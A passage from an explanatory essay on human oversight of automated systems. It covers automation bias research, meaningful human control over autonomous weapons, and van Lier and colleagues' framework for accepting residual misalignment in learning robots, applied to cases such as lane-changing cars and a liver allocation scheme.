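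Investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone, but she says she was checking work messages on another device, as the company had told her to. She was the only party charged, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. If she couldn't realistically have prevented the crash, having her there added little control but meant there was someone to blame.

Reviewers with more time still tend to defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced this deference but did not prevent it.

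However, people do catch some errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had other information about the family, which probably helped. But reviewers can also add errors, as Waymo's remote assistant did by wrongly telling a car that a school bus had no active signals.

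These studies measured whether people notice mistakes, but an endorsed divergence may not involve one. If a coordinator overrides the neutral system whenever she would prefer the certain rescue, she restores her own judgement and the town loses the extra lives. If she overrides it only when she has information the system lacks, such as that the road to Accident 2 is blocked, the town keeps most of the gain, but she still has to accept choices she dislikes. A rescue service that allows overrides needs to tell its staff which kind of override it wants.

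Campaigners and diplomats have argued since about 2013 that autonomous weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", because a person who only presses an approval button has no real control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

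A car can meet these conditions without anyone holding the steering wheel, so they can apply even when it acts too fast for a passenger to intervene. The lane-changing car could meet both, because it responds to its designers' reasons and its choice can be traced to engineers who knew what their rule would do. But it doesn't respond to the cautious owner's reasons, and whether that matters depends on whose reasons are relevant, which is the moral proxy problem again. Meaningful control can rule out choices for which nobody is accountable, but it can't prevent disagreement between two groups of people who both understand the machine.

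### Deciding how much misalignment to accept

If no remedy can match every machine to everyone's judgement, designers need a standard for the remaining mismatch. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) propose one for robots that keep learning after release. They argue that such robots can never be fully aligned with human values, because people disagree about who should choose the values and which to include, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to teach robots the full complexity of those values.

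They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builders do, so builders limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground underneath. The risk that remains after such precautions is called residual risk, and van Lier and colleagues set three conditions for accepting it:

- **Limited.** There must be credible limits to the harm, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are.
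- **Justified.** The people responsible must be able to defend it publicly, including who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress.
- **Modifiable.** It must remain possible to change the assessment as new facts emerge.

Public acceptance is not enough to meet the second condition. People may put up with a machine because they lack information or have no alternative. A car owner, for example, may be unable to buy a car that follows a different rule.

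The proposal also introduces the robot in stages. Developers first test what the robot can do and remove features that give a false impression of its abilities, such as eyes that can't see. Experts and other stakeholders then decide where it may work. Next it learns on the job in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where several people can supervise it and phase out unwanted behaviour. Individuals may use it at home only after that, within limits set by the earlier stages. At each stage the robot can be sent back or stopped.

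van Lier and colleagues designed this for behaviour that nobody foresaw. An endorsed divergence is different because the designers know about it and could remove it tomorrow. Removing it would create another risk, though. If the cars stopped changing lanes, more people would die. The condition that risk must be limited is therefore hard to apply to either rule alone. Deaths are irreversible, and van Lier and colleagues say that a low probability doesn't make an irreversible harm acceptable, but both rules cause deaths. The useful comparison is between the two rules, and the proposal doesn't explain how to make it.

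It also says little about who decides that a choice is misaligned. The lane-changing car is perfectly aligned with its designers but badly aligned with a cautious owner. The organisational stage aims to find behaviours acceptable to everyone, but the car must follow one of the two lane rules, and neither would be acceptable to everyone. In practice the group of experts and stakeholders would have to decide, with no rule for weighing the extra deaths against the owners' objections.

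The other two conditions fit endorsed divergence much better. Having to justify who bears the risk would force the designers of the overtaking planner to explain why the cyclist should bear all of it. It would also have raised the awkward question of why younger patients in the UK's liver scheme should be disadvantaged by a five-year limit that existed because of missing data.

That scheme shows that a public body can revise a policy it once endorsed, but the review did not come until seven years after the scheme began. Even when a risk can be modified, the people it harms may wait years for the change, so the condition would need a deadline and someone other than the designers to enforce it.
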